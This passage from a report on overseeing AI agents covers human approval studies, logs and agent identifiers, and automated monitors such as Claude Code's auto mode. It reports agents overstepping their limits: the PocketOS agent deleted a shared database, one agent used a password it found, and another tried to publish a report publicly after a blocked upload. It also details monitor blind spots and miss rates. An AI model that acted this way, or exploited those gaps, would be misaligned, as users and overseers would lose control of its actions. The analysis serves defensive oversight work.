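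Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people who do not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who reviewed every action one at a time blocked 59.6% of this overreach and took about eight seconds per decision.

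For another 44 participants, a model let eight routine actions through and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants still approved 46% of the overreach, even though they had fewer prompts to read and the model had in effect picked out the ones that deserved attention.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that the user was away. Yan's figures therefore mix poor detection with a willingness to accept unrequested help.

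Both experiments found higher detection rates than Anthropic's, most likely because judging requests was the participants' whole task and bad requests were common. Anthropic's testers had coding to do, and met one dangerous command in an otherwise ordinary session. Harmful actions are probably rarer still in everyday use. In these respects Anthropic's experiment is closer to real supervision, though it has other faults.

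Detection can also be much worse. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an attacker had manipulated the agent they were working with.

### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing an agent's work afterwards gives people more time and lets them see the whole result. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills use a coding agent to write short functions. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

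Participants who missed a defect were usually confident in the finished code, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but they often chose the wrong extra checks, such as rerunning the example they already had or asking the agent to check its own work.

One task was to total a club member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

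Better displays seem to improve speed more than accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three 12-person studies of a web-browsing agent. They first found that the agent's long lists of steps and summaries were tiring to read and made small errors easy to miss. One participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket contained only two.

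The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Measuring review time alone would have made the display look like a clear success. However, with only 12 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

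### Why reviewers miss harmful actions

Approval fatigue, the usual explanation, fits the decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment well, but it cannot explain why the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts. It also explains little of Yan's result, since no participant faced more than 18 decisions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may also keep approving out of habit or because they need to get on with their work. Developers should therefore be careful about treating repeated approval as growing trust and giving the agent wider permissions, because users may not be paying attention.

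Another cause is that approval prompts often contain too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative form it found. Even an alert reviewer can fail if the screen leaves out the important fact. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest this matters a lot, because refusals of unsafe requests rose by more than 20 percentage points once people could see the details, the instructions and the history.

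Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues connect it with anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own. An approval prompt always shows people the agent's chosen command before they have formed their own view.

People tend to check reliable systems less, because each success gives them another reason to stop. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described looking closely at an AI system's work at first, then deciding to leave it alone once it seemed to be doing a good job. This can be sensible when little is at stake, but it becomes a problem when the person does the same on a task where a single mistake has serious consequences.

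Supervisors also lose situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening and what it implies for the next step. Someone who does a task personally gains this awareness with almost no extra effort. A supervisor who was answering email while the agent worked has to reconstruct it from a log, and approval prompts arrive when the agent reaches a step that requires approval, even if the supervisor is busy with something else. In the invoice example, a person who had copied the rows by hand would have known immediately what was in report.csv.

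These problems are much older than AI agents. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that a designer who tries to eliminate human operators still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including checking that the automatic system is working properly and taking over when it isn't. Ironically, the designer then relies on people for the hardest parts of the work, after removing them from the rest because they are unreliable.

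*Ironies of automation* (2020), a blog post about Bainbridge's paper, quotes its summary of 1950 research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that it is humanly impossible for operators to do the basic job of monitoring for unlikely abnormalities.

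Operators also lose skill through lack of practice, and skill made a large difference in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill was the only thing in this experiment that helped people supervise agents, and using agents may erode it.

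### Remedies for poor review

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to support reviewers. They base these proposals on earlier research and do not test them, so evidence about agents has to come from other studies. Four of the proposals directly address the failures above.

**Planted errors.** A deployer can insert known errors into an agent's output and see whether its reviewers catch them. Anthropic's experiment used this method. About 100 planted errors would measure a team's detection rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should get a break, a change of task or retraining.

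This is the best supported of the four as a way of measuring review, but it is less clear whether it also improves review. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. But everyone received this feedback, so practice could explain some of the gain.

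The effect may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that an occasional planted error would not keep people alert for long.

**Batch review.** Reviewing a whole unit of work at once lets a person judge related actions in context. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more when they have something substantial to judge. Hossain and colleagues' results also support showing an action together with its history. But the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment reviewed complete pieces of work and still missed most of the hidden defects. Batching reduces interruptions and supplies context, but the reviewer still has to work out what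 to test. It also comes too late for an action that takes effect before the batch is complete.

Rotating people between tasks, with enforced breaks, should limit the damage from fatigue. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the benefit. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but the rate later fell to 5%. If breaks fully restored attention, reviewers would stay near 17% and would still miss about five dangerous commands out of six. Nobody has yet shown that breaks restore attention this well for people supervising agents.

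**Separation of roles.** The person who reviews an action should not be someone who benefits from its approval. A developer who wants a feature finished, for example, has a reason to click "approve". The case for separation is mostly common sense, and there is little evidence from agents. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they had no stake in the software they were working on, but they may have wanted to get through the session. An outside reviewer also knows less about what the user wanted, and reviewers often need that knowledge to recognize a bad action.

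Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking reviewers directly. If a reviewer spends less and less time on each decision while approving just as many, their attention may be slipping. The researchers acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know they are being timed could also wait a few seconds before clicking.

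Improving the information on reviewers' screens has stronger experimental support than rotation or separation of roles. Yet in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers using the best display still let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they had reason to expect unsafe requests half the time.

### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that many experienced users have shifted to approving fewer individual actions and interrupting the agent more often. Among the company's own staff, however, average human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So interruption rates don't always rise, and a falling rate may just mean that the agent needs less help.

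The study also looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex. A model classified the actions and sometimes labelled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the true figures are probably lower. The decline makes sense because a complex task has more steps to approve, but it leaves people less involved where the agent's work is hardest to check afterwards.

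Agents can make up for some of this by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps only when the agent is unsure, and in the PocketOS deletion the agent was confidently wrong.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an exploratory study of software developers, found that they start overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the task, and continue by checking its progress as it works. Counting approvals and interruptions therefore captures only part of their oversight.

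People probably use their attention better by stepping in when something looks wrong than by approving every action. But the February study did not measure how many harmful actions people stopped or missed, so there is no figure for this approach to compare with the 13.6%. Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it to see whether it works. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

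### How many reviewers full supervision would take

Even good reviewers can check only a limited number of actions. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 agents and each takes 300 actions a day. Reviewing all 300,000 actions at 20 seconds each would take about 1,667 hours a day, which would require about 208 full-time reviewers working eight hours each without a break.

Twenty seconds is an assumption, but the experiments suggest that it is a reasonable one:

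| Review in the experiment | Time per action | Reviewers needed | Unsafe or unrequested actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan: everyday tasks, each action approved separately | 8 seconds | 83 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 16 seconds | 170 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues: combined effect in one statement | 33 seconds | 346 | 76% |
| Hossain and colleagues: full log | 39 seconds | 402 | 68% |

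The times from Hossain and colleagues are medians. A few slow decisions would push the average higher, and the number of reviewers with it.

With 208 reviewers, each would cover about five agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) cites several studies in which oversight got worse when one operator monitored several agents, vehicles or robots under time pressure or in cluttered conditions.

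The work would also be monotonous. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, the organisation would have 30 harmful actions a day, and a reviewer judging 1,440 actions per shift would see one about every seven working days. The testers in Anthropic's experiment were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which a reviewer spending 20 seconds on each would reach in less than 17 minutes. If the 208 reviewers performed like those testers, together they would stop about four harmful actions a day at the testers' average catch rate of 13.6%, and one or two at the later rate of 5%. Alternating half an hour of review with half an hour of other work might help, but would double the number of staff to about 417.

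Reviewing only irreversible actions would greatly reduce the work. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its models appeared to be irreversible. If the same share held here, about two reviewers could check the 2,400 irreversible actions a day. But something would first have to identify those actions correctly, and reversible actions can also do harm.

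### What a random sample can show

Organisations can also check a random sample. A 1% sample of the 300,000 actions contains 3,000, which is again about two people's work.

With 30 harmful actions a day, each has a 99% chance of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is 0.99 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 74%, so the sample contains at least one on only 26% of days. The reviewer must then recognise it. If reviewers catch 13.6% of the harmful actions they see, the chance that they catch at least one on a given day is

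1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.136)³⁰ ≈ 4%.

On average they would catch one about every 25 days, during which the agents would have taken some 750 harmful actions.

A clean sample can still leave many harmful actions undetected. Suppose perfect reviewers check 3,000 actions and find nothing wrong. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the reviewers can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.1%. That still allows up to about 300 harmful actions a day, ten times as many as this example assumes.

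If reviewers catch only 13.6%, the same clean sample is consistent with up to about 2,200 a day. Perfect reviewers would need a clean sample of about 30,000 actions to show that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000, and reviewers who catch 13.6% would need more than 200,000.

Sampling works much better for common problems. If agents broke a minor rule in 1% of their actions, a daily sample of 3,000 actions would contain about 30 violations, and reviewers who caught only 13.6% of them would still find about four a day.

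## Traceability: logs, agent identifiers and registers

Traceability is the ability to establish, after a harmful action is discovered, which agent took it, for whom and on whose authority. It differs from monitoring because a record can exist without anyone examining it. For example, a company can store every transcript for years and open one only when a customer disputes a charge.

Monitoring is also possible with very little traceability. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare a messaging app's filter, which can delete a harmful message instantly, with a stored chat log. The filter works without the log. Some cloud companies offer language models on terms that rule out keeping logs but allow automatic checks for abuse.

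Four kinds of record help people trace what agents do:

| Tool | What it records | Who holds it | Question it answers | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | An agent's inputs, outputs and actions | The deployer, and each service the agent uses | What did the agent do? | What happened on other companies' systems |
| Agent identifier | A code for an agent, perhaps linked to a person or company | The deployer attaches it and services receive it | Which agent was it, and who answers for it? | Whether the action was permitted |
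| Delegation record | Who gave authority to whom, for what and until when | The parties involved, or an independent store | On whose authority did the agent act? | Whether the result was what the user meant |
| Public register or index | Who is behind an identifier, or facts about agents as products | A public body, a company or researchers | Whom can I contact, or what has the developer disclosed? | What a particular agent did on a particular day |

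### Activity logs

The deployer can keep the fullest log because everything the agent receives and sends passes through the deployer's systems. A service that the agent uses, such as a booking site, can log only the requests it receives, but it has the best record of what those requests changed. Chan and colleagues therefore consider both logs useful.

How long to keep a log depends on the harm it may be needed to explain. A log covering a few days of commands may be enough to explain a deleted file. But the 2024 paper also describes an agent that screens and interviews job applicants and decides whom to hire. If it treats one group unfairly, the pattern may become clear only when someone compares hiring across many companies, perhaps long after the agent has stopped running.

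Many products show their users much less than a full log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) compiled public information about 30 prominent agents. Ten provided a detailed trace of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. For many business agents, the researchers could not tell whether customers could monitor individual runs.

### Agent identifiers

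An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's messages or requests that indicates an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. The 2024 paper "Visibility into AI Agents" leaves open which outputs should carry an identifier, who should see it and how specific it should be. An identifier can also link to an "agent card" that describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people and companies behind it. If a regulator received reports of an agent running a financial scam, it could use the identifier on the transactions to find the agent's card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down.

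*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes agent IDs, each of which would identify one instance of an agent, meaning the agent as it runs for a particular user with its own history and tools. The ID could carry certificates, for example about which tools the agent can access. It could also link to a verified person or company, much as a licence plate links a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep that identity private and disclose it when someone needed it for legal action, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

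Existing technology can trace some of an agent's activity. When a user gives an agent access to an online account, the service often issues an OAuth token, which lets software into the account without the user's password. The token connects the agent's actions to that account, but it works only for that service, so it can't link them to the agent's activity elsewhere. It also can't link a sub-agent to the agent that started it. IP addresses, the numbers that devices use on the internet, can't reliably make these links either, because they can change and several people can share one.

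Certificates could also mislead people. The 2025 paper cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The same could happen with agents if the least careful developers had the most to gain from a certificate and nobody checked their claims.

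### Records of delegated authority

Auditors need to know whether an agent was authorised to act, as well as which agent it was. A delegation record therefore states who gave authority to whom, for what and until when. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of an agent that lets a sub-agent send email until 10:30 that morning. The draft also covers records of what the user asked for and approved, what each agent did, and how permissions changed. All of these records would share a trace identifier, so that an auditor could link records from different companies.

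Authority is harder to check once it passes from one company to another. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), another draft standard, starts from the rule that each step in a delegation chain should only narrow the authority passed on. With existing tokens, an outside company often cannot verify that this rule was followed and has to trust the company that issued the token.

For purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses "mandates". Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, describes these as cryptographically signed objects that record what a user has authorised an agent to do. According to AP2's documentation, the mandates provide proof of the user's intent and an audit trail for disputes.

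"Intent" is probably too strong a word. A signature can prove that someone with the user's key approved a particular text and that nobody has changed it since. If an agent drafted the text and the user approved it without reading it, the mandate has the same weakness as any other approval prompt.

### What companies and standards bodies have built

At the end of 2025, only 7 of the 30 agents in the index had published stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a site verify where they came from.

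Developers have a reason not to identify their agents, since a website that recognises an agent can block it. Amazon, for example, threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Websites may want to block agents for commercial as well as security reasons. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that an agent challenges some existing business models when it compares prices and buys without its user seeing an advert. Identifiers are therefore unlikely to spread unless websites offer recognised agents something in return, such as faster access.

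Official standards are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), outlining a project to demonstrate how organisations could identify agents, link them to users and log their actions. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 responses. In November, however, the project was still only planned. It would begin with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources, which are much harder to trace.

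The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is also discussing the problem. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a session to set up a working group on agent records. The IETF's page on the request (2026) lists it as declined on 6 July, although Flanagan reports that a session took place at a later meeting in San Francisco. Another discussion there was about the difference between identifying a piece of software and identifying one instance of it. For example, a shop may know which company's agent sent a request but not whose copy of the agent it was.

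Payment companies have produced many competing protocols for AI agents. PYMNTS (2026), in *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, expects no single one to win. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes an effort to make them work together. Governments could also build on systems they already have. Estonia announced plans in June 2026 to give agents official digital identities. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, explains that this would extend the country's existing system for delegating authority, without giving agents legal personhood.

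### Registers and the AI Agent Index

A register could link an agent's identifier to whoever is responsible for the agent, as vehicle registers do for licence plates. Chan and colleagues (2025) leave open whether such a register should exist. One approach is to build on existing company records. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, describes such a proposal from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of identification codes for companies.

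The AI Agent Index describes products and does not track individual agents. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and selected 30 general-purpose agents that were popular or came from major developers. They recorded 45 facts about each, relying on public information and without testing the agents' behaviour. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30.

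Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, such as whether the developer had published test results. The researchers left 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) blank because they found no public information, compared with 92 of the 1,110 other entries (8%).

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
| Business agents | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) |
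| Chat agents, including some coding tools | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight points. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Covering the agent matters because a model that is safe in conversation may not be safe with access to a company's database. The developers of 25 of the 30 agents had disclosed no internal safety results.

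A developer with a blank entry may have done testing and kept the results private, but customers can't use unpublished results to choose between agents. The selection also favours well-known products, so the figures may not apply to smaller developers. Some of the information will have changed since the end of 2025.

### Tracing a purchase that went wrong

Agents already buy things for many people. Birch (2026) notes in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* that Meta named shopping as the most common use of its Muse agent in October 2026, with purchases averaging over $200.

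Suppose a user asks an assistant to buy a black ink cartridge. The assistant delegates the purchase to a shopping agent run by another company, and a colour cartridge arrives. The assistant may have left out the word "black", the shopping agent may have ignored it, or the shop may have mislabelled the product, and a different company would be responsible in each case.

| Who holds the record | What it shows | What is missing |
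|---|---|---|
| User | The original request, the assistant's report and the payment | Everything in between |
| Deployer of the assistant | The request and the message to the shopping agent | How the shopping agent chose the product |
| Deployer of the shopping agent | The message it received, the products it considered and the order | The user's original request |
| Model provider | The text that went into and came out of the model, if the provider keeps logs | Whether the order went through, and often who the user was |
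| Shop | The product, price, payment and delivery address | What the user wanted, and perhaps that an agent placed the order |

The first gap in the trail appears when the assistant hands the task to the shopping agent, which another company runs. Without a shared identifier, someone has to match the two companies' records by time and wording, and both companies have to cooperate. The user may have no contract with the shopping agent's company. If the word "black" appears in the assistant's log but not in the shopping agent's, one of the logs is wrong or incomplete, and each company has an interest in blaming the other.

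The trail breaks again at the shop if the shopping agent used the website like a person with an ordinary browser, because the shop can't tell that an agent placed the order. An OAuth token would show which account the shopping agent used but would not identify the assistant. The model provider's logs might help, but the two agents may use models from different providers, and either deployer may have chosen a service that keeps no logs.

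A shared trace identifier would repair both breaks if every company recorded it. An auditor could then follow the identifier from the user's request to the cartridge order and see where "black" disappeared. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar case in which a user asks for a cheap flight, the request passes through three companies' agents, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket.

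A delegation record alone would not be enough for an auditor. Permission to spend up to $40 on an ink cartridge covers either colour, so the record would show only that the agents stayed within their authority. To check which colour was requested, the auditor also needs the wording of the request, which is often the part with the most personal information.

Even a complete record of an agent's actions does not establish who should pay for any harm, because several companies contribute to what the agent does. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. Requiring each company to disclose information does not settle how they should share responsibility.

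### Agents on private hardware

Users can download some models and run them on their own computers, in which case no model provider has a log. Someone planning a crime might do this deliberately.

The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues offers two partial answers. Companies that rent out computing power could look for customers with very large deployments and ask them to show that they keep logs or use identifiers. Services could also turn away agents without an identifier. A bank could do this even if the agent ran on a home laptop, because the agent would still need the bank to move money.

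Small deployments could easily escape the first measure, and agents that imitate human users could escape the second. Refusing unidentified agents also has a drawback for honest users. If banks and shops accepted only agents from a few approved companies, people would have to use those companies even if their logging was intrusive. Chan and colleagues suggest free, open systems that would let anyone add an identifier, but they acknowledge that voluntary standards may not deter malicious users. They also suggest limiting the requirement to high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. This seems sensible, since a shop selling ink cartridges has much less need to know who is behind each agent.

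### The privacy cost of logging

An agent that manages someone's email, shopping and medical appointments produces a detailed record of that person's life. Flanagan gives the example of a person looking for a flight. Web tracking might reveal that they visited several airline sites, but the agent's instructions could reveal that they have a medical condition, are on a tight budget and are going to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. Identifiers add to this exposure if they let different services link their records about the same person.

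The main reply to privacy objections is that records can be useful without being open to everyone. Researchers could work with statistics, while investigators could see a named person's log only after showing a compelling need. Services can check an agent's authority without always learning who granted it. For some purposes, a deployer can check actions as they happen without keeping a record of them.

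Kühlewind and Birkholz add technical protections. A public log could hold only a hash, a short code computed from the record, which an auditor could later use to check that nobody has altered the original. The entry would still reveal that an interaction took place, and when. An agent could also use a different identifier with each service, but this would remove the link that an investigator needs in the cartridge case. Encrypting the shared identifier so that only an auditor can read it would keep the link but hide it from the shop. That looks like the better compromise, though people would have to trust the auditor.

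### Logs within an agent's reach

An agent that can edit files may also be able to edit its own log. Claude Code, for instance, saves its transcripts on the same computer where it runs commands. An agent could damage such a log without meaning to hide anything, for example by deleting old files to free up space. OpenAI's July 2026 incident also involved altered records.

The remedy is to keep a copy of the logs where the agent cannot change it. Even a small company can do this by sending its logs to a separate account for which the agent has no credentials. Kühlewind and Birkholz go further and treat the agent as untrusted throughout. In their design, services record the requests they receive, and an independent party stores the records. The most important records also go into a log that allows additions but no changes.

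This protects a record from later tampering but does not ensure that it was accurate when written. Comparing records from several parties helps reveal false entries, because a false entry in one record may conflict with the others. According to the draft, its design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

### Records and prevention

A perfect log would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was lost in nine seconds, but traceability may still prevent some harm indirectly. People may be less willing to misuse agents if others can trace the misuse to them, and developers can study logs to improve the software that checks agents' actions. An identifier can also prevent harm directly when a service uses it to refuse a request.

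Logs, agent identifiers and registers are useful only if somebody uses the records. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a log is only evidence, and that accountability also requires someone who can question what happened and order a correction. The person harmed may not be the agent's user. If an agent cancels another passenger's booking, the airline and the deployer may both have complete logs while the passenger does not know that an agent was involved. To challenge the cancellation, the passenger needs to know who was responsible, and needs a reference for the action and a way to reach someone who can reverse it.

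## Automated monitoring: software that checks what agents do

An automated monitor is software that examines an agent's actions or reasoning and blocks or reports some of them. Software can review everything agents do, while people can review only a small part. Most monitors are themselves AI models, so they make mistakes too, and even a low error rate produces many mistakes when agents take millions of actions.

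### When monitors act and what they read

A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs. Only this kind of monitor can stop an immediate, irreversible action such as the PocketOS deletion. But the agent has to wait for each check, and a false alarm holds up legitimate work. Developers also have to decide when to block a risky change, and Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the trade-off. Blocking the change as soon as the agent makes it will stop a lot of work that would never have done harm, while waiting until the agent runs or publishes it leaves fewer chances to catch it.

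An alerting monitor checks an agent's actions as it works and, if something looks wrong, notifies someone who can stop the run. The agent doesn't have to wait, and the monitor can consider several actions together, which helps when each looks harmless on its own. But the action that raised the alert has already happened, and someone must be available to respond. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors all internal use of that model with tools, and the system pages people who can stop the work.

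A monitor that reviews runs afterwards has the most time, so it can read the whole transcript and use a slower, more capable model. It can also give a graded judgement, whereas a blocking monitor must answer yes or no. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has had models score complete coding runs from 1 to 10 for severity. Reviewing afterwards can still prevent harm that hasn't happened yet, for example by catching harmful code before anyone runs it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) recommends automated code review as one monitor among several, because agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly.

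| When the monitor acts | Time available | Main cost | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Seconds at most | Delays, and interrupted work after a false alarm | The action itself |
| During the run | Seconds to minutes | People on call to respond | Later actions in the same run |
| After the run | Hours or days | Computing, and time to investigate | Only harm that has not yet taken effect |

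Some monitors read only an agent's actions, such as commands and messages, while others also read its chain of thought. More information helps a monitor judge an action in context, but Apollo Research notes that it also makes the check slower and more expensive, and exposes the monitor to any malicious instructions hidden in the material. Models also tend to become less reliable when their input is very long.

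### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode is a blocking monitor that checks an agent's actions but not its reasoning. Anthropic designed it mainly to catch two kinds of mistake, both of which the PocketOS agent made. An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, such as when it treats a shared database as a test copy.

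One of the cases in Anthropic's engineering post comes from the company's own incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the current documentation, sets out what happens to such a command:

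1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require an approval prompt. Auto mode sets aside any allow rule broad enough to let almost any code run.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder without a check, with a few exceptions such as edits to its own settings.
3. Everything else goes to the monitor, including most shell commands and network requests. The deletion command reaches this step.
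4. If the monitor blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way.

The monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier, normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, whichever model the agent uses. It receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's actions apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification cannot affect the monitor's decision. It also removes the results of actions, since a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted to hijack the agent, a technique called prompt injection. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

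If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", a monitor that lacks the agent's messages and the results of its actions cannot tell whether the agent found that name in a list or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, however, adding this information made the monitor worse at catching overeager behaviour. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest harmful ones, but it also blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

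According to the engineering post, the monitor first makes a quick decision to allow or block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision. It would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the branches on their own computer.

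The documentation lists dozens of actions that the monitor blocks by default, including mass deletions in cloud storage, changes to live systems, sending sensitive data to outsiders, and editing Claude Code's own transcripts. One rule covers deleting a database or similar resource that the agent did not create and the user did not name, which closely matches the PocketOS case. A user can override most blocks by asking for the specific action, but the monitor should never approve some actions, such as leaking secrets, even on request.

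Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to stop the agent from uploading its changes. The monitor rereads the conversation at each check, so it can miss a limit if the message that set it was removed when Claude Code condensed a long session. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule that forbids the action.

After the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude Code failed to upload a report to a company drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The monitor blocked that attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next. Because the agent can try something else, a false alarm normally leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the run.

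Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and approval prompts return. It resumes if the user approves the action. In unattended runs, nobody is there to approve it. According to the engineering post, Claude Code ended such runs at this point, but under the current rules it only withholds the blocked action and the agent keeps working. Long jobs are therefore more likely to finish, but an agent that keeps attempting harmful actions can continue all night with the monitor as the only check on it.

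### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic has published miss rates and false alarm rates for both stages of the check. The results come from an earlier version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
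| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also makes the monitor miss more than twice as many harmful actions. Anthropic accepted this because a monitor that blocked one harmless action in 12 would be very annoying, and users might switch it off.

The 17% figure is the most informative of these because it comes from actions agents really attempted, but with only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a monitor to recognise.

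In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. The difficulty is working out what a short, vague request authorises, so better detection of dangerous commands would not fix this.

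A monitor with a low false alarm rate can still block many harmless actions if it checks enough of them. Anthropic reports that the monitor blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and calls this evidence that the monitor is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could explain the figure. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session in which it checks 26 of them has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false alarm.

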